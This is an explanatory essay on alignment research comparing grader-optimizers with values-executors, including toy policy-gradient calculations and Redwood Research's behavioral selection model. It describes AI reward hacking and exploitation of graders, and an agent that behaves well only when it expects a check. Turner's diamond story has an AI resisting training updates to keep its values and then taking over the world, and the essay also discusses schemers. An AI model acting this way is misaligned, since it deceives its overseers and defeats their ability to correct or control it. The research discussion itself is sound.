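An agent can reject exhaustive search on general grounds like these, but avoiding a particular bad idea is harder, because the agent has to predict that a thought will mislead it before having the thought. This is easy when the thought involves a hostile superintelligence, but a flawed design for a press may look just like a good one. Turner accepts that his agents will make such mistakes, and claims only that they won't seek them out.

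A correspondent gave Turner an example. Value-child reads some popular neuroscience and concludes that he gets distracted because nobody has operated on his brain to make him work harder. He asks a friend to do it, and the friend's amateur neurosurgery kills him. Turner agreed that this could happen, and that value-child would have overrated the plan. But value-child wanted to work harder, so he would have been glad if someone had pointed out the error in time. Turner also conceded that value-child would be fooled if someone who wanted him to work as little as possible controlled everything he saw.

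Pursuing one value can also distort an agent's judgment about another. Suppose a person wants to buy a golden laptop because they like luxury, and they tell themselves that the purchase will stimulate the economy and so help people. They have this thought because it makes the purchase appeal to their altruism. Turner says that people usually call this motivated reasoning, and he expects it to disappear once an agent is smart enough to reach some kind of settlement among its values. Until then, the agent has a small-scale version of the grader-optimizer's problem, with altruism as the grader in this example.

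Another commenter doubted that an agent's habit of avoiding bad plans would be more reliable than the value it is supposed to protect. Suppose 1,000 plans would break the agent's value by producing "Liemonds", which it would wrongly count as diamonds. These plans are rare among all the possible ones, but optimizers are good at finding rare plans. If we restrict the agent's thinking so that only five of them remain, it is still searching a space that contains them. A defender of Turner's view replied that the agent isn't looking for such plans. Someone who wants a million dollars makes more progress by thinking about available work than by studying how their own mind registers success, so training would make the second kind of thought rarer. The commenter thought this described a rather dumb agent, since a smart one compares many plans, but didn't expect most agents to try to fool themselves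 into believing they were rich. The dispute is therefore mainly about plans that an agent misjudges without knowing it, which its good intentions don't do much to prevent.

Turner also imagined an exchange with Nate Soares, another alignment researcher. The imaginary Soares asks whether getting smarter means considering more options, which would bring the optimizer's curse back. Turner answers that an agent that cares about diamonds won't want to get "smart" in a way that makes it delude itself. The imaginary Soares points out that the AI then has to solve the alignment problem for its own successors. Turner grants this but thinks the AI has advantages that human designers lack. Shah was more worried about this step. He expects that if people could edit their own brains, several would not be careful enough to avoid destroying themselves.

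### Errors by what standard

An agent can try to avoid errors in its own judgement only if there is something for that judgement to be wrong about. Vivek Hebbar, who took part in the same discussion, proposed a model of this. In his model, U_ideal is the utility function the agent would ideally follow, and Eval is the evaluator in the agent's head, which estimates U_ideal by rough reasoning. Suppose Eval rates the plan "search a huge number of plans and carry out the one that Eval rates highest". Eval can infer from how it operates that some plans would get a high score from Eval and a low one from U_ideal, so it gives the search a low rating and the agent doesn't run it. The model also explains why an agent would improve its own judgement. If Eval rates another evaluator, Eval₂, as a better estimate of U_ideal, the agent will replace Eval with Eval₂.

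In Hebbar's model, the agent avoids fooling itself even though it uses scores for everything. It resembles the agent that gave up two diamonds to test its press because it knew that its predictor was unreliable. Evaluation-child has no such reason for caution, because he treats his model of his mother as the final standard and not as an estimate of something else.

Wei Dai asked what the ideal is. He had no description of his own ideal utility function that he would consider safe to maximise. One candidate is coherent extrapolated volition, roughly what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. But Dai had come across this idea on a blog, and he wondered what he was supposed to have been approximating before that. He could also change his mind about it. When Dai evaluates a plan, he uses a mixture of gut feeling, explicit reasoning, philosophy and remembered conclusions.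 He knows this mixture can fail, because he has done things he later regretted and has seen people fall for propaganda. He tries to improve it by looking for patterns in people's mistakes, working through ethical dilemmas and talking to selected people.

Another participant suggested judging evaluations by hindsight. If a friend persuades you that you will like coffee, and you then taste it and find it disgusting, your earlier evaluation was wrong. This standard doesn't require an ideal utility function, but hindsight can be corrupted too. The Bill who wants to believe that he has diamonds will be satisfied in hindsight if he succeeds in deluding himself.

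Turner liked Hebbar's comment but doesn't think people have an ideal utility function in addition to their ordinary values. On his view, the same crude influences that make someone reach for candy also combine to make them reflect on and improve their judgement. This avoids Dai's question, but if an agent has no standard beyond its present values, it is hard to say when a change in those values would be a mistake. This matters a lot for human values, where the standard itself is in dispute, but hardly at all for diamonds, since we can look at the tray.

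### Almost-value-child

Shah's main objection was that Turner hadn't explained how an agent would come to have the right values. He argued that a useful AI of either design has to select its plans strongly for something, and that the plans will turn out badly if that something differs from what people want. In a grader-optimizer, this mismatch leads to plans that trick the evaluator, while in a values-executor it means the agent has values nobody intended. Shah thought Turner had described the first danger well but had recommended values-executors without comparing it to the second.

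Shah asked why the mother in the parable doesn't get "almost-value-child", who values doing challenging things that require hard work. This boy signs up for harder and harder courses, and his grades get worse.

Shah also described how training could produce such an agent. Suppose an AI shows its overseer a picture of diamonds, and the overseer mistakes them for real ones and gives a reward. Training then strengthens whatever led the AI to show the picture, and the AI comes to value pictures of diamonds. Or suppose the AI makes real diamonds because it thinks "this will make pretty, transparent rocks". The overseer rewards it, training strengthens that thought, and much later the AI fills the universe with clear quartz. The second case is more troubling because the overseer was right to give the reward.

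Turner replied that Shah was applying an argument about graders to agents whose values guide the search rather than serve as its target. He added that there is no exactly correct way to love one's mother, yet people keep loving theirs over time.

Shah answered that he was talking about values for the wrong thing, not values with missing pieces. A value for pictures of diamonds is complete and works perfectly well, and because it directs the agent's planning, a smarter agent will get more pictures. Shah is right about this. In terms of Turner's candy example, valuing pictures or quartz is like replacing candy with flowers, not like deleting the rule about salivating. It is less clear how often such errors would occur. One mistaken reward among thousands might leave only a faint liking for pictures, or one that is active in very few situations.

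Byrnes thought that the two designs have the same problem, except that with a values-executor we can temporarily forget that the programmer exists. If the AI's idea of a diamond differs from the programmer's, the AI will think it has found a brilliant way to make diamonds, and the programmer will think it has exploited a loophole. Turner had answered a similar point by saying that if he likes lattes and his child likes mochas, the child isn't searching for drinks on which their tastes differ. Likewise, an AI that wants paperclips is a danger to people who value love because it may take control and leave little room for love, which it can do without looking for disagreements. Turner's reply describes the AI's motive fairly, but Shah was asking about the outcome, which is no better.

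### With the overseer and without

Shah also said Turner judged the two designs by different rules. When Turner discussed grader-optimizers, he included the person responsible for the grader, so he found an obvious conflict between an agent trying to fool the grader and a person trying to prevent it. When he discussed values-executors, he looked only at the AI, with its values already in place. Shah thought the difference disappeared if both designs were treated the same way.

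He first considered the AI without its overseer. The Bill who wants to think he has diamonds isn't in conflict with himself. He might even guard against errors by studying consciousness before sticking electrodes into his brain, to make sure the person who ends up feeling rich in diamonds is still him. An AI that values diamonds has similar worries. Suppose it finds a way to make diamonds that uses less energy but leaves some impurities. With fleets of factories, even a 0.001% improvement is worth having, so it has to work out how impure a diamond can be before it stops being a diamond.

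Foster replied that the AI's desire for diamonds also guides how it thinks about impurities. It might decide that 99.9% purity is acceptable, but only if it first finds a way to commit to never lowering the threshold again. Shah agreed that it would try to avoid errors, and said that a thoughtful Bill would do the same by his own standards.

Shah then included the overseer in both cases. People who train a values-executor have to work to make its values match theirs. If they don't quite succeed, the AI will look for plans that its own values favour and that its overseers may hate, so the AI and its overseers are working at cross purposes in this case too. Foster objected that the AI has no interest in widening the gap between its values and human ones, and would want to stop its values from drifting. Shah replied by rewriting Foster's paragraph with a grader in place of the values: a grader-optimizer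 has no interest in widening the gap between evaluations and diamonds either, and would want to protect its grader from change.

He then challenged Foster to describe a failure of a grader-optimizer for which he couldn't produce a matching failure of a values-executor. Stories about what an agent "cares" about wouldn't count unless they ended in a bad outcome. In his example of a matching pair, one AI, called Bob, is a grader-optimizer who hacks his brain so that he feels he has lots of diamonds. Another Bob is a values-executor who came to value the sight of diamonds because he could see them whenever he got a reward, and he hacks his brain too.

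After a conversation with Turner, Shah went through some more practical arguments for values-executors, including one about information. If a grader sees only a finished plan, such as making a certain DNA sequence and releasing it in a pond, it may not be able to tell what the plan is for, though the agent that came up with it knows. Shah replied that a good grader would also see the agent's reasoning, and perhaps its whole training history. Trainers of values-executors need this information too, because an overseer who lacks it during training will reward pictures of diamonds.

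Another argument is that a values-executor needs accurate rewards only during training, while a grader has to withstand every plan the agent comes up with for as long as the agent runs. Shah doubted that a values-executor could safely keep getting smarter unless it had learned to be careful about changing itself. A good grader could provide a similar safeguard by rejecting any plan that made the agent much smarter without improving the grader. Shah's plan was to use a robust grader during training. He wasn't proposing to build a grader-optimizer deliberately, but he thought it would be fine if training happened to produce an agent that wanted that grader's approval.

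The plan needs a grader robust enough that the agent can't exploit its remaining errors. Turner is about 95% confident that nobody will train a grader that is secure against an agent of similar intelligence, and about 90% confident even if the grader is reasonably smarter than the agent. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from the research organisation FAR.AI, offers some evidence for his view. It points out that even systems with superhuman skill in a narrow domain, such as the game-playing program AlphaZero, are highly vulnerable to deliberate attack, and suggests that worst-case performance may continue to lag behind average performance. However, a values-executor would presumably recognise diamonds with a network that has similar weaknesses. Its only advantage is that it wouldn't try to exploit them itself, and it would still have to deal with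 anyone else who did.

### One requirement or two

Foster said that a grader-optimizer wants to manipulate its grader even when everything goes according to plan. Shah replied that if everything went according to plan, the grader would be perfect and the agent couldn't manipulate it. They meant different things by "plan", so Foster set out what each design requires.

The designers of a grader-optimizer have to get two things right. The agent must base its decisions on what it thinks the grader would say, and the grader must give its highest evaluations to plans that really produce diamonds, whatever plans the agent comes up with. A values-executor only has to base its decisions on what it thinks will produce diamonds, since it then has its own reason to improve its judgement.

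One might object that Foster assumes the agent has a correct concept of a diamond. He answered that a grader-optimizer needs a correct concept of its grader, and he saw no particular reason why that would be easier to teach. Neither concept has to be foolproof. Someone could trick a values-executor with cubic zirconia, or a grader-optimizer with a fake video of its grader awarding a high mark. But only the grader-optimizer's designers also have to find a grader that nobody can exploit, which Foster thought was by far the hardest part.

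Another participant compared the effort each design requires. If giving an agent the intended aim takes d₁ and securing the grader takes d₂, then a grader-optimizer requires d₁ + d₂ and a values-executor only d₁. Shah replied that d₂ would be close to zero for anyone who had already put in d₁. He argued that both tasks are hard because it is hard to judge an AI's plans accurately. An overseer who can do that won't reward pictures of diamonds, and can use the same skill to build a grader that doesn't rate them highly. He admitted that the argument was loose, since an 80% solution might be good enough for instilling values, while securing a grader might take more than 99%.

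This admission could decide the matter. Suppose the overseer would wrongly approve 100 of a million possible plans. If the agent tries 10,000 plans at random during training, it will receive one mistaken reward on average. A grader-optimizer that later searches all million plans will find all 100 errors. So the same overseer may be good enough to train a value but far too error-prone to serve as a grader. This doesn't solve the quartz problem, though, because even if all 10,000 rewards are correct, they may fit a value for transparent rocks just as well as a value for diamonds.

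Foster thought the underlying problem was instead to understand the reasons behind an AI's decisions. People who could do this while training a values-executor would see which thoughts they were strengthening, and could avoid rewarding the one about transparent rocks. With a grader-optimizer, they could check whether it expected a high evaluation because the plan was good or because it had found a flaw in the grader. Foster thought this was more promising than examining the plans themselves, since a capable agent working against its examiners would probably outwit them. Shah said he would count this as a way of judging plans accurately, so little disagreement remained about the underlying problem.

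Foster accepted that values-executors aren't obviously more promising, though on balance they still seemed so to him. Even if people could read a grader-optimizer's reasons, they would have an agent that wants high evaluations and a restraint that stops it from deceiving them. The agent wouldn't care whether the restraint stayed in place, so the system would be safe only as long as people maintained the restraint. Foster didn't see why anyone who understood an AI that well wouldn't use that understanding to give it the right aims directly.

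Shah answered that people don't know what they want an AI to want. They might prefer that it only do some scientific work, or that it help them with the philosophy needed to decide. Someone who trains a values-executor has to choose between rewarding diamonds and rewarding sapphires, but a grader can allow for uncertainty about which is better and give its highest rating to a plan that would help resolve it. Shah expected some third design to suit such tasks best, but of these two he would currently choose grader-optimizers.

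Foster had already raised two points that weaken this advantage. A values-executor can learn to defer to people, since an agent that values helping someone who is hurt has to find out what would help them. And a grader-optimizer will help its grader reflect only if the grader rates that plan above every plan that would trick it. So Shah's reason for preferring grader-optimizers also depends on a very good grader.

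### Where the disagreement lies

Turner tried to locate his disagreement with Shah by estimating how hard each of them thought the various steps were:

| Step | Turner's view | Shah's view, as Turner guessed it |
|---|---|---|
| Getting an agent to aim at a grader's evaluations | Very, very hard | Hard |
| Getting an agent to have a chosen value | Moderate to hard | Hard |
| Getting good results from an agent that aims at evaluations | Extremely hard | Very hard |
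| Getting good results from an agent that has the chosen value | Hard | Hard |

Turner thought they differed mainly over the steps in which designers give an agent its aim. Shah didn't comment on the individual estimates. He replied that he still had no definition of a grader-optimizer that met his conditions.

Most of the argument depends on whether rewards that are nearly always right would teach an agent to value diamonds or something that merely accompanied them. If Shah is right to worry about quartz, an agent that is careful not to fool itself will be better at getting quartz. The comparison with grader-optimizers also depends on whether judging plans well enough to train a value is much easier than judging them well enough to secure a grader. If it is, Foster's extra requirement is a real disadvantage, and if it isn't, Shah can treat the two designs as about equally hard. Finally,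 Turner needs an agent that keeps recognising misleading thoughts as it becomes capable of more complicated ones. Wanting to avoid mistakes isn't enough to ensure this, as value-child's decision to have brain surgery shows.

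## How reinforcement learning could produce each kind

Rewards that are nearly always right might teach an agent to value diamonds, quartz or the grader's approval. Which one it learns depends on how rewards change its network. An exact formula describes a single update in policy-gradient training, and the reward plays a smaller part in it than one might expect.

### The policy-gradient update

Write π(a|s) for the probability that the policy takes action a in situation s. The advantage, A(s, a), is how much better the result of the action was than expected. Policy-gradient training changes the network's adjustable numbers in the direction

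E[A(s, a) × ∇ log π(a|s)].

E is the average over the situations and actions that come up in training. The gradient, ∇ log π(a|s), gives the rate at which the log of the action's probability changes as each parameter increases. In practice, the training software estimates the average from a batch of attempts and adjusts the parameters slightly in the direction of that estimate.

The gradient determines which of the network's parameters change and in what proportion. It depends on the network's current state, especially which concepts were active when it chose the action. The reward affects the change only through the advantage, which scales the whole change, or reverses it if the result was worse than expected. As in the Pac-Man example, the network doesn't need to represent the advantage. Turner suggested calling reward a "cognition-updater" because the word "reward" makes it sound like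 something the agent must enjoy.

### Two inputs that always occur together

Suppose two inputs inside the diamond maker's network affect whether it runs a plan. The network represents "diamond ahead" with strength 1 and happens to represent "grader will approve" more strongly, with strength 2. The two inputs always occur together in training. The network multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results to get a score z, and runs the plan with probability 1/(1 + e^−z).

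Both weights start at zero, so the score is 0 and the probability is 0.5. The agent happens to run the plan, and the result is better than expected, with an advantage of 1. For this policy, the gradient for each weight is the strength of its input times one minus the probability of the action. With a step size of 0.5, one update does the following:

| | Diamond ahead | Grader will approve |
|---|---|---|
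| Strength of the input | 1 | 2 |
| Gradient | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| New weight | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Added to the action's score | 0.25 | 1.0 |

The score is now 1.25, and the agent runs the plan 78% of the time. The grader's approval has four times as much influence as the diamond, although both inputs received the same reward. The stronger input gained more weight, and the network then multiplied that weight by the input's strength. If we swapped the two strengths, the same reward would produce an agent that responds mainly to diamonds. More training doesn't change the four-to-one ratio as long as the inputs occur together at these strengths.

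The difference shows only when a plan has a diamond or approval but not both. The agent runs a plan with a diamond and no approval 56% of the time, and a plan with approval and no diamond 73% of the time. If a trainer can set up a case with approval and no diamond, and penalises the plan with an advantage of −1, one update reduces approval's contribution from 1.0 to 0.46 and leaves the diamond's at 0.25.

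An input that raises an action's score is very different from a motive, and a real network also has to build its inputs. But Turner similarly assumes that real networks learn most easily by using concepts they already have. If so, a designer who wants an agent to value diamonds should make sure it has a strong concept of a diamond before the rewards begin.

### A training story for diamonds

*A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* (Turner, 2022) describes how ordinary methods might produce an AI that wants diamonds. Turner invented many of the details, and he thought advanced AI would more probably come from language models than from a robot like the one in his story. He also accepted that the AI might kill everyone, because he only wanted to know whether designers could give an AI a value of their choice.

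1. A network learns to predict a large collection of data that includes a lot about diamonds. It then learns to control a robot by imitating people in simulations, some of whom walk up to diamonds because they want them. It now has a concept of a diamond, and nobody has given it a reward.
2. The trainers reward the robot for approaching a diamond. Since the network already represents the diamond in front of it, a small change is enough to give it a rule like "if there is a diamond nearby, approach". To prevent the rule from applying to anything shiny, the trainers put a sapphire, five chairs or some other white shiny object in the diamond's place and penalise the robot for approaching. Turner imagined between 50 and 1,000 trials of this kind.
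3. The tasks get harder and come to include mazes and games of chess, but each one ends near a diamond. Rewards in a maze strengthen maze-solving as well as the interest in diamonds, whereas rewards in every task strengthen the interest in diamonds. The trainers also offer gambles. Taking two diamonds for certain brings a penalty, and taking a 50% chance of five brings a reward, which favours the choice with more diamonds on average.
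4. The AI learns how its own training works and realises that further updates could weaken its interest in diamonds. It would then make fewer diamonds, so it tries to prevent this. It can test an update on a copy of itself, or restore an earlier version if its values have drifted.
5. The AI takes over the world. With its possible rivals gone, its various aims, such as making diamonds, being near them, gaining power and winning games, settle into a stable arrangement in which diamonds dominate, and it makes a great many of them.

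In the toy case, the first stage gives "diamond ahead" a high strength, the second separates it from similar inputs, and the third makes it the one thing that all the tasks share. Turner wants the trials with sapphires and chairs to happen before the robot understands that it is in training. Until then, it can't approach the right objects merely to stop the trainers from changing it, so its behaviour reflects what it really responds to.

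Nate Soares objected that a robot trained only to approach diamonds would never become intelligent. Trainers would have to give it tasks that require thought, and the rewards would then also strengthen aims such as understanding the world or using memory efficiently. Turner replied that his story already included such tasks and that he didn't mind if the AI also valued understanding things. Soares also expected the interest in diamonds to split into interests in glitter, stylish cuts and being close to diamonds. This was one of Turner's main worries, but he thought fairly simple measures would deal with it.

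Soares's objection to the later stages is harder to answer. A person may greatly enjoy mocking their opponents and feel only slightly uneasy about it, yet the unease may outweigh the enjoyment when they think it over. Similarly, the interest in diamonds could be the AI's strongest motive and still not survive reflection. Turner answered that an AI that decides mainly on the basis of diamonds would reject any plan to adopt values that lead to fewer of them. This is convincing if the interest in diamonds still guides the AI's decisions while it reflects. One reader doubted that it would, because he expected motives closely tied to planning, such as curiosity or a drive for power, to have the advantage. He expected the other motives to end up like his own urge to eat ice cream, which he plans around and doesn't consider important.

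### When the trainers make mistakes

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, thought most of the story was right but considered one assumption fatal. The second stage seems to need trainers who always reward the AI correctly. Wentworth argued that if they make mistakes, the AI will learn whatever process actually produces the rewards, because that process matches every reward, including the mistaken ones that the concept "diamond" fails to match.

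Quintin Pope replied that networks rarely work out the distant causes of what they observe. People, for example, learn about their brain's reward circuitry from neuroscience, not from noticing what feels good. Wentworth partly accepted this, but pointed out that the AI only has to pick up a simple pattern in its trainers' mistakes, which doesn't require understanding the trainers. In an experiment on learning from human feedback, a simulated robot learned to hold its gripper in front of a ball so that it looked to the human judge as if it had grasped it.

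Turner gave two examples of mistakes trainers might make: rewarding uncut gems less reliably than cut ones, and rewarding too rarely when in a bad mood. Wentworth noted that both mistakes withhold rewards the AI deserved, which does little harm. He was worried about rewards for convincing fakes. An AI may well have a concept that covers both diamonds and fakes that fool most people, since jewellers use them in similar ways. Every rewarded fake strengthens this concept rather than the concept of a real diamond. Trials with obvious fakes help a little, but trainers can only penalise the fakes they recognise.

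Turner replied that the AI would end up valuing both, and that many other rewards, such as those for collecting diamonds in a video game, would have little to do with how a diamond looks. The effect of a few mistaken rewards depends on how a concept gains influence. Suppose 10 out of 1,000 rewards are for fake diamonds. If each reward adds about the same amount of influence, as in the toy case with equal inputs and small steps, the concept that includes fakes gets 1,000 units and the concept of real diamonds gets 990. Wentworth, however, expected influence to grow exponentially. If each mistake doubled the relative influence of the concept that includes fakes, 10 mistakes would give it an advantage of about 1,000 to one.

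Neither Wentworth nor Turner had evidence that would settle this. Wentworth later said that his argument didn't depend on exponential growth, because there are many other ways training could end up favouring whatever best matches the rewards. For example, training might go on for a very long time on varied data, or a concept with a small advantage might win every internal competition. Turner relied on the hope that an AI with many slightly different concepts of a diamond would still act sensibly. Wentworth answered that the mistakes in these concepts are likely to be similar, so one plan could exploit them all.

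Wentworth also noticed that the robot gets rewards for approaching diamonds but not for making them. It might come to want diamonds near itself, or even dislike diamonds that are far away. He suggested rewarding it for making more diamonds. Turner agreed that trainers could add this reward, though he expected an AI that liked acquiring diamonds to think of making them anyway.

Another reader asked whether the AI would first learn to exploit its trainers' mistakes or to protect its interest in diamonds. If it starts exploiting mistakes early, each success strengthens the habit, which may overtake the interest in diamonds. If it first comes to care about diamonds and understands that exploiting a mistake would change what it cares about, it has a reason to avoid doing so. Wentworth thought that controlling one's own training was a very advanced skill that would come too late. A defender of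 the story thought that an AI would learn early to predict how its own habits change, just as people knew that vices grow stronger with practice long before they knew about neurons.

This explanation assumes that what the AI learns early in training has a lasting effect, and it's unclear how far this holds. One commenter suspected that it holds less in larger networks, because each update changes them only slightly and strengthens everything that would have helped, not just what already controls the network's behaviour. He added that larger networks usually also train on more data, which might restore the effect. He found it too convenient that real training should differ from ideal learning in exactly the ways needed for alignment. Turner answered that being convenient doesn't make something false, which is true, but the size of the effect still has to be measured.

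### How training could reward an interest in reward

In his July 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner denied that reinforcement learning usually produces agents that mainly want reward. He calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably prefers getting the reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting the reward. A grader-optimizer is slightly different because it wants high scores for its plans. But when a grader produces the rewards, thoughts about the score and thoughts about the reward lead to much the same actions, and training could strengthen either in the same way.

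The most direct route starts with an agent that is already thinking about reward. Turner gives the example of a person eating pizza with friends. The taste triggers a reward in the brain, and credit assignment strengthens the thoughts that led to it. If those thoughts were "it'll be fun to see my friends" and "the pizza shop is nearby", the person becomes more likely to go out for pizza with friends. If the thought was "eating pizza will activate my reward circuitry", the person becomes slightly more interested in reward for its own sake, and with enough repetition that interest may come to dominate.

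In 2022 Turner considered this route unlikely for an AI, because a system at the start of training wouldn't think about reward. He argued that a robot in a blue room would have no more reason to think "if putting trash away will lead to reward, pick up the trash" than to think the same about seeing a blue wall. By the time it understood reward, it would already care about putting trash away. It would realise that pressing its reward button would train it to press the button again instead of collecting trash, so it would leave the button alone. Pope added that it might still want to control the button, to prevent anyone from changing its values. Turner did expect capable agents to develop a weaker, secondary interest in reward, as the AI in his diamond story does.

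In 2025, Turner withdrew the argument about timing. He explained that in 2022 he had been most comfortable thinking about robots trained by reinforcement learning, and hadn't fully understood that a language model has learned what reward is before reinforcement learning begins. Such a model can therefore have thoughts about reward from the start, and training can strengthen them. In the toy case, pretraining on text would give "grader will approve" a positive strength before the first reward.

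He gave two more reasons why he considered reward optimization more likely than he had in 2022. Language models are trained on many stories in which clever AIs pursue reward, and a model may do the same once it represents itself as a clever AI. He had also come to think that developers can fairly easily give a language model a priority of their choice, and that reward is no harder to instill than any other priority. A developer could tell the model to pursue reward, then train it on the results.

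Turner still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't turn a system into a reward optimizer unless someone sets out to make one. He would admit he was wrong if a system from standard training chose a higher reward over a completed task more than 70% of the time, across varied tasks, and tried to influence the reward signal itself. Hardcoding the answers to a programming test wouldn't count, because an agent may do this kind of specification gaming without caring about reward. Turner also stands by his more basic claims that reward isn't by definition an agent's goal and that reward functions in realistic settings don't represent goals. These claims are compatible with his revision because they aren't predictions about which goals training will produce.

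### Tasks that share only the grader

Training on many different tasks could also favour pursuing the grader's approval. Suppose an agent learns ten tasks, each with its own input, such as "diamond ahead" or "sonnet finished". The input "grader will approve" is present in all ten, and every input has strength 1. With the same step size as before and one rewarded attempt at each task, the weight for the grader's approval grows to about 1.55, while the weights for the individual tasks reach between 0.09 and 0.25. On an eleventh task, whose own input still has zero weight, the agent would pursue approval 83% of the time.

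Turner had acknowledged this possibility in 2022. If an agent is trained both to solve mazes and to write sonnets, thinking about reward helps it with both tasks, while thinking about mazes helps only with the mazes. But most tasks also require the agent to do what someone asked, so varied training could just as well strengthen an interest in following instructions. In Turner's diamond story, every task ends with a diamond, which strengthens the agent's interest in diamonds in the same way. The danger of strengthening an interest in reward is greatest when the tasks have nothing in common except the grader, or when the grader often approves of something other than what the agent was asked to do.

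### Penalties for what the trainers catch

Trainers can try to fix this by penalising an agent that pursues approval dishonestly, but they can only penalise what they notice. Suppose the diamond maker can tell when somebody is going to check the tray. If somebody checks, a plan that the grader approves but that makes no diamonds brings a penalty. If nobody checks, it brings a reward. One set of weights that fits these incentives has approval add 2 to the score, a diamond add 5 and an expected check subtract 5:

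| | Somebody will check | Nobody will check |
|---|---|---|
| Approved plan with diamonds | runs it 88% of the time | runs it over 99% of the time |
| Approved plan without diamonds | runs it 5% of the time | runs it 88% of the time |

The agent still responds to approval and has also learned when to be careful, but trainers who check the tray will think they have nearly solved the problem.

This can only happen if the agent can predict the checks. If it can't, large enough penalties reduce the influence of approval itself. If the trainers check a random 10% of attempts, the penalty for an empty tray has to be more than nine times the reward to make the average return from cheating negative. Even random checks don't help with a fake that the trainers wouldn't recognise on inspection.

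### The selection argument

Training keeps changing a network in whatever way brings more reward, so one might expect that training for long enough would produce an agent that wants reward, regardless of these details.

Turner replies that this argument would also wrongly imply that animals try to maximise their inclusive genetic fitness, roughly the number of copies of their genes that they pass on, because evolution selected them for it. He also argues that selecting for reward selects equally for whatever always accompanies it. If an agent gets a reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object in sight, then training selects equally for getting the reward, reaching the goal and reaching red things.

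Paul Christiano found this unpersuasive. He agreed that training won't find a perfect policy, and that the result may not be describable as optimizing anything. But he argued that once a system understands the world well, choosing actions it expects to lead to reward will tend to do better than trying to complete the task, so he usually expects training to move toward the first policy. The two policies do equally well only if the reward matches the task perfectly, which takes extraordinary effort to arrange.

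Christiano also rejected the suggestion that training can't produce thoughts about reward in a system that doesn't yet have them. A language model starts from statistical associations between words and somehow ends up taking account of their meaning, although it initially had no thoughts about meaning for training to strengthen. He gave little weight to the comparison with people, since human brains contain much besides a system for learning from reward. People's desire for their children to succeed and their fear of death don't look to him like products of such a system.

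Turner answered that a policy's higher reward may be a reason for training to arrive at it, but doesn't explain how training would get there. A language model learning to predict text receives an exact correction for every word, whereas an agent learns from the results of its own actions, and a cautious agent may never take the action that would change its values. Turner made a similar point about mathematical proofs that reinforcement learning finds the best policy. These proofs assume that the agent tries every action, which would soon kill a real agent. If taking cocaine were extremely rewarding and the only cocaine was on the other side of the world, an agent that met this assumption would eventually travel there and take it.

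The argument from evolution shows that selecting for something doesn't guarantee an agent that wants it, and Turner claimed no more for it than that. However, his point about what accompanies reward applies only to things that always accompany it. In the toy case the two inputs never occur separately, so the reward can't favour one over the other. But if the trainers reward even one convincing fake, that reward favours approval over diamonds. Real graders will make this mistake fairly often, and only reward itself accompanies every reward. So Christiano is right that training creates a pressure toward reward-seeking, though a weak pressure may not overcome the agent's existing interest in diamonds.

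### Fitness and starting points

In December 2025 Mallen and Shlegeris brought these arguments together in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. In their model, an AI's decisions come from many cognitive patterns, which are computations that influence what the AI does. A pattern gains influence if it leads to behaviour that causes training to strengthen it. To predict how much influence a motive will gain, one draws a causal diagram, works out what an AI with that motive would do, and checks how far this behaviour leads to the motive controlling the AI when the developer releases it.

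The example is an AI that writes code and gets its reward from the number of tests its code passes plus the score from a reward model. An AI that only wants to pass correct tests does well. But it would do better if it also passed the tests that contain mistakes and wrote code that the reward model likes. Three kinds of motive lead to the highest reward:

- Fitness-seekers want reward, or something closely linked to keeping their influence over the AI's behaviour. An AI that wants approval from the grader used in training belongs here.
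- Schemers want something that they can get later if they keep their influence, such as paperclips in the distant future. They pursue reward as a means.
- Kludges are mixtures of narrower motives, such as passing tests in one setting and pleasing the user in another, that together happen to produce the most rewarding behaviour.

The AI in Turner's diamond story becomes a schemer. When it is able to steal diamonds, it realises that stealing them would be unwise and waits until it can take over. It is a values-executor, because it cares about diamonds and not about anyone's evaluation. Mallen and Shlegeris note that scheming is often cited as the scariest class of motives. A grader-optimizer that wants approval might be easier to control, because fitness-seekers seem somewhat likely to keep following local incentives after release, though Mallen and Shlegeris don't claim that such AIs are safe.

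An AI that honestly tries to follow its instructions is not among these three, because it gets less reward whenever training rewards disobedience. Developers can make training more likely to produce such an AI by correcting the reward or changing the instructions. For example, if a task rewards hardcoded answers and the instructions permit them, an AI that gives them is still following its instructions, so the reward no longer weakens the AI's motive to follow them.

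Fitness is only one influence on which motives an AI ends up with. Mallen and Shlegeris compare the process to Bayesian inference, in which a conclusion depends on what seemed likely beforehand as well as on the evidence. What an AI learned in pretraining affects which motives it starts with, and training may stop long before the most rewarding motive becomes dominant. In an invented example, a model starts with 90 times as much inclination to follow instructions as to seek reward, and each exploitable task doubles the relative influence of reward-seeking. Reward-seeking overtakes instruction-following after the seventh such task. If the model never discovers the exploits, instruction-following keeps its original advantage. Mallen and Shlegeris suggest that many current models finish training without learning some kinds of cheating that would have been rewarded, because they never tried them.

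Other considerations favour different motives. A network may need less capacity to represent one simple motive, such as seeking reward, than a collection of narrow ones. There are many more possible long-term goals than ways of wanting reward, which favours schemers if training picks roughly at random. But schemers have to work out each time why getting a reward serves their goal, and training may favour faster thinking. An AI that pursues reward for years as a means to another goal might lose that goal through disuse and come to want reward for its own sake. Nobody has measured how strong these effects are, so the model is more useful for listing possibilities than for assigning probabilities to them.

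Developers also test an AI before they release it, and these tests can expose plain reward-seekers. If developers credibly offer a high reward for doing something harmful, an AI that wants only reward will accept, even though it knows they will then retrain it. An AI that wants to keep its influence will refuse, as an honest one would.

A follow-up note, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, says the model leaves out what happens when an AI reflects on its own motives, and that such reflection "might be the dominant cause". It also predicts that AIs that communicate with each other and keep learning will change their motives after release through something like human culture. Soares had found the same gap in the diamond story.

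### Learned value functions and built-in search

Turner's essay on reward is mainly about training without a built-in planner. Some systems have a value function, which predicts how much reward will follow from a situation, and some of these use it to search for good plans.

A value function usually learns from its own mistakes. Write V(s) for the reward it predicts from situation s onward. If the agent receives a reward r and moves to situation s′, the error in the prediction is

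r + V(s′) − V(s),

and training moves V(s) part of the way toward correcting it. (Many versions give less weight to later rewards.) Suppose the agent predicts 60 when the press is running, and the day then ends with a reward of 100 and nothing further to come. The error is 40, so the agent comes to value a running press more highly. It may go on valuing it for some time after the carbon has run out. An agent that chooses by V therefore doesn't necessarily pursue reward. It pursues whatever V has learned to associate with reward, which could be diamonds, a running press or signs that the grader is pleased.

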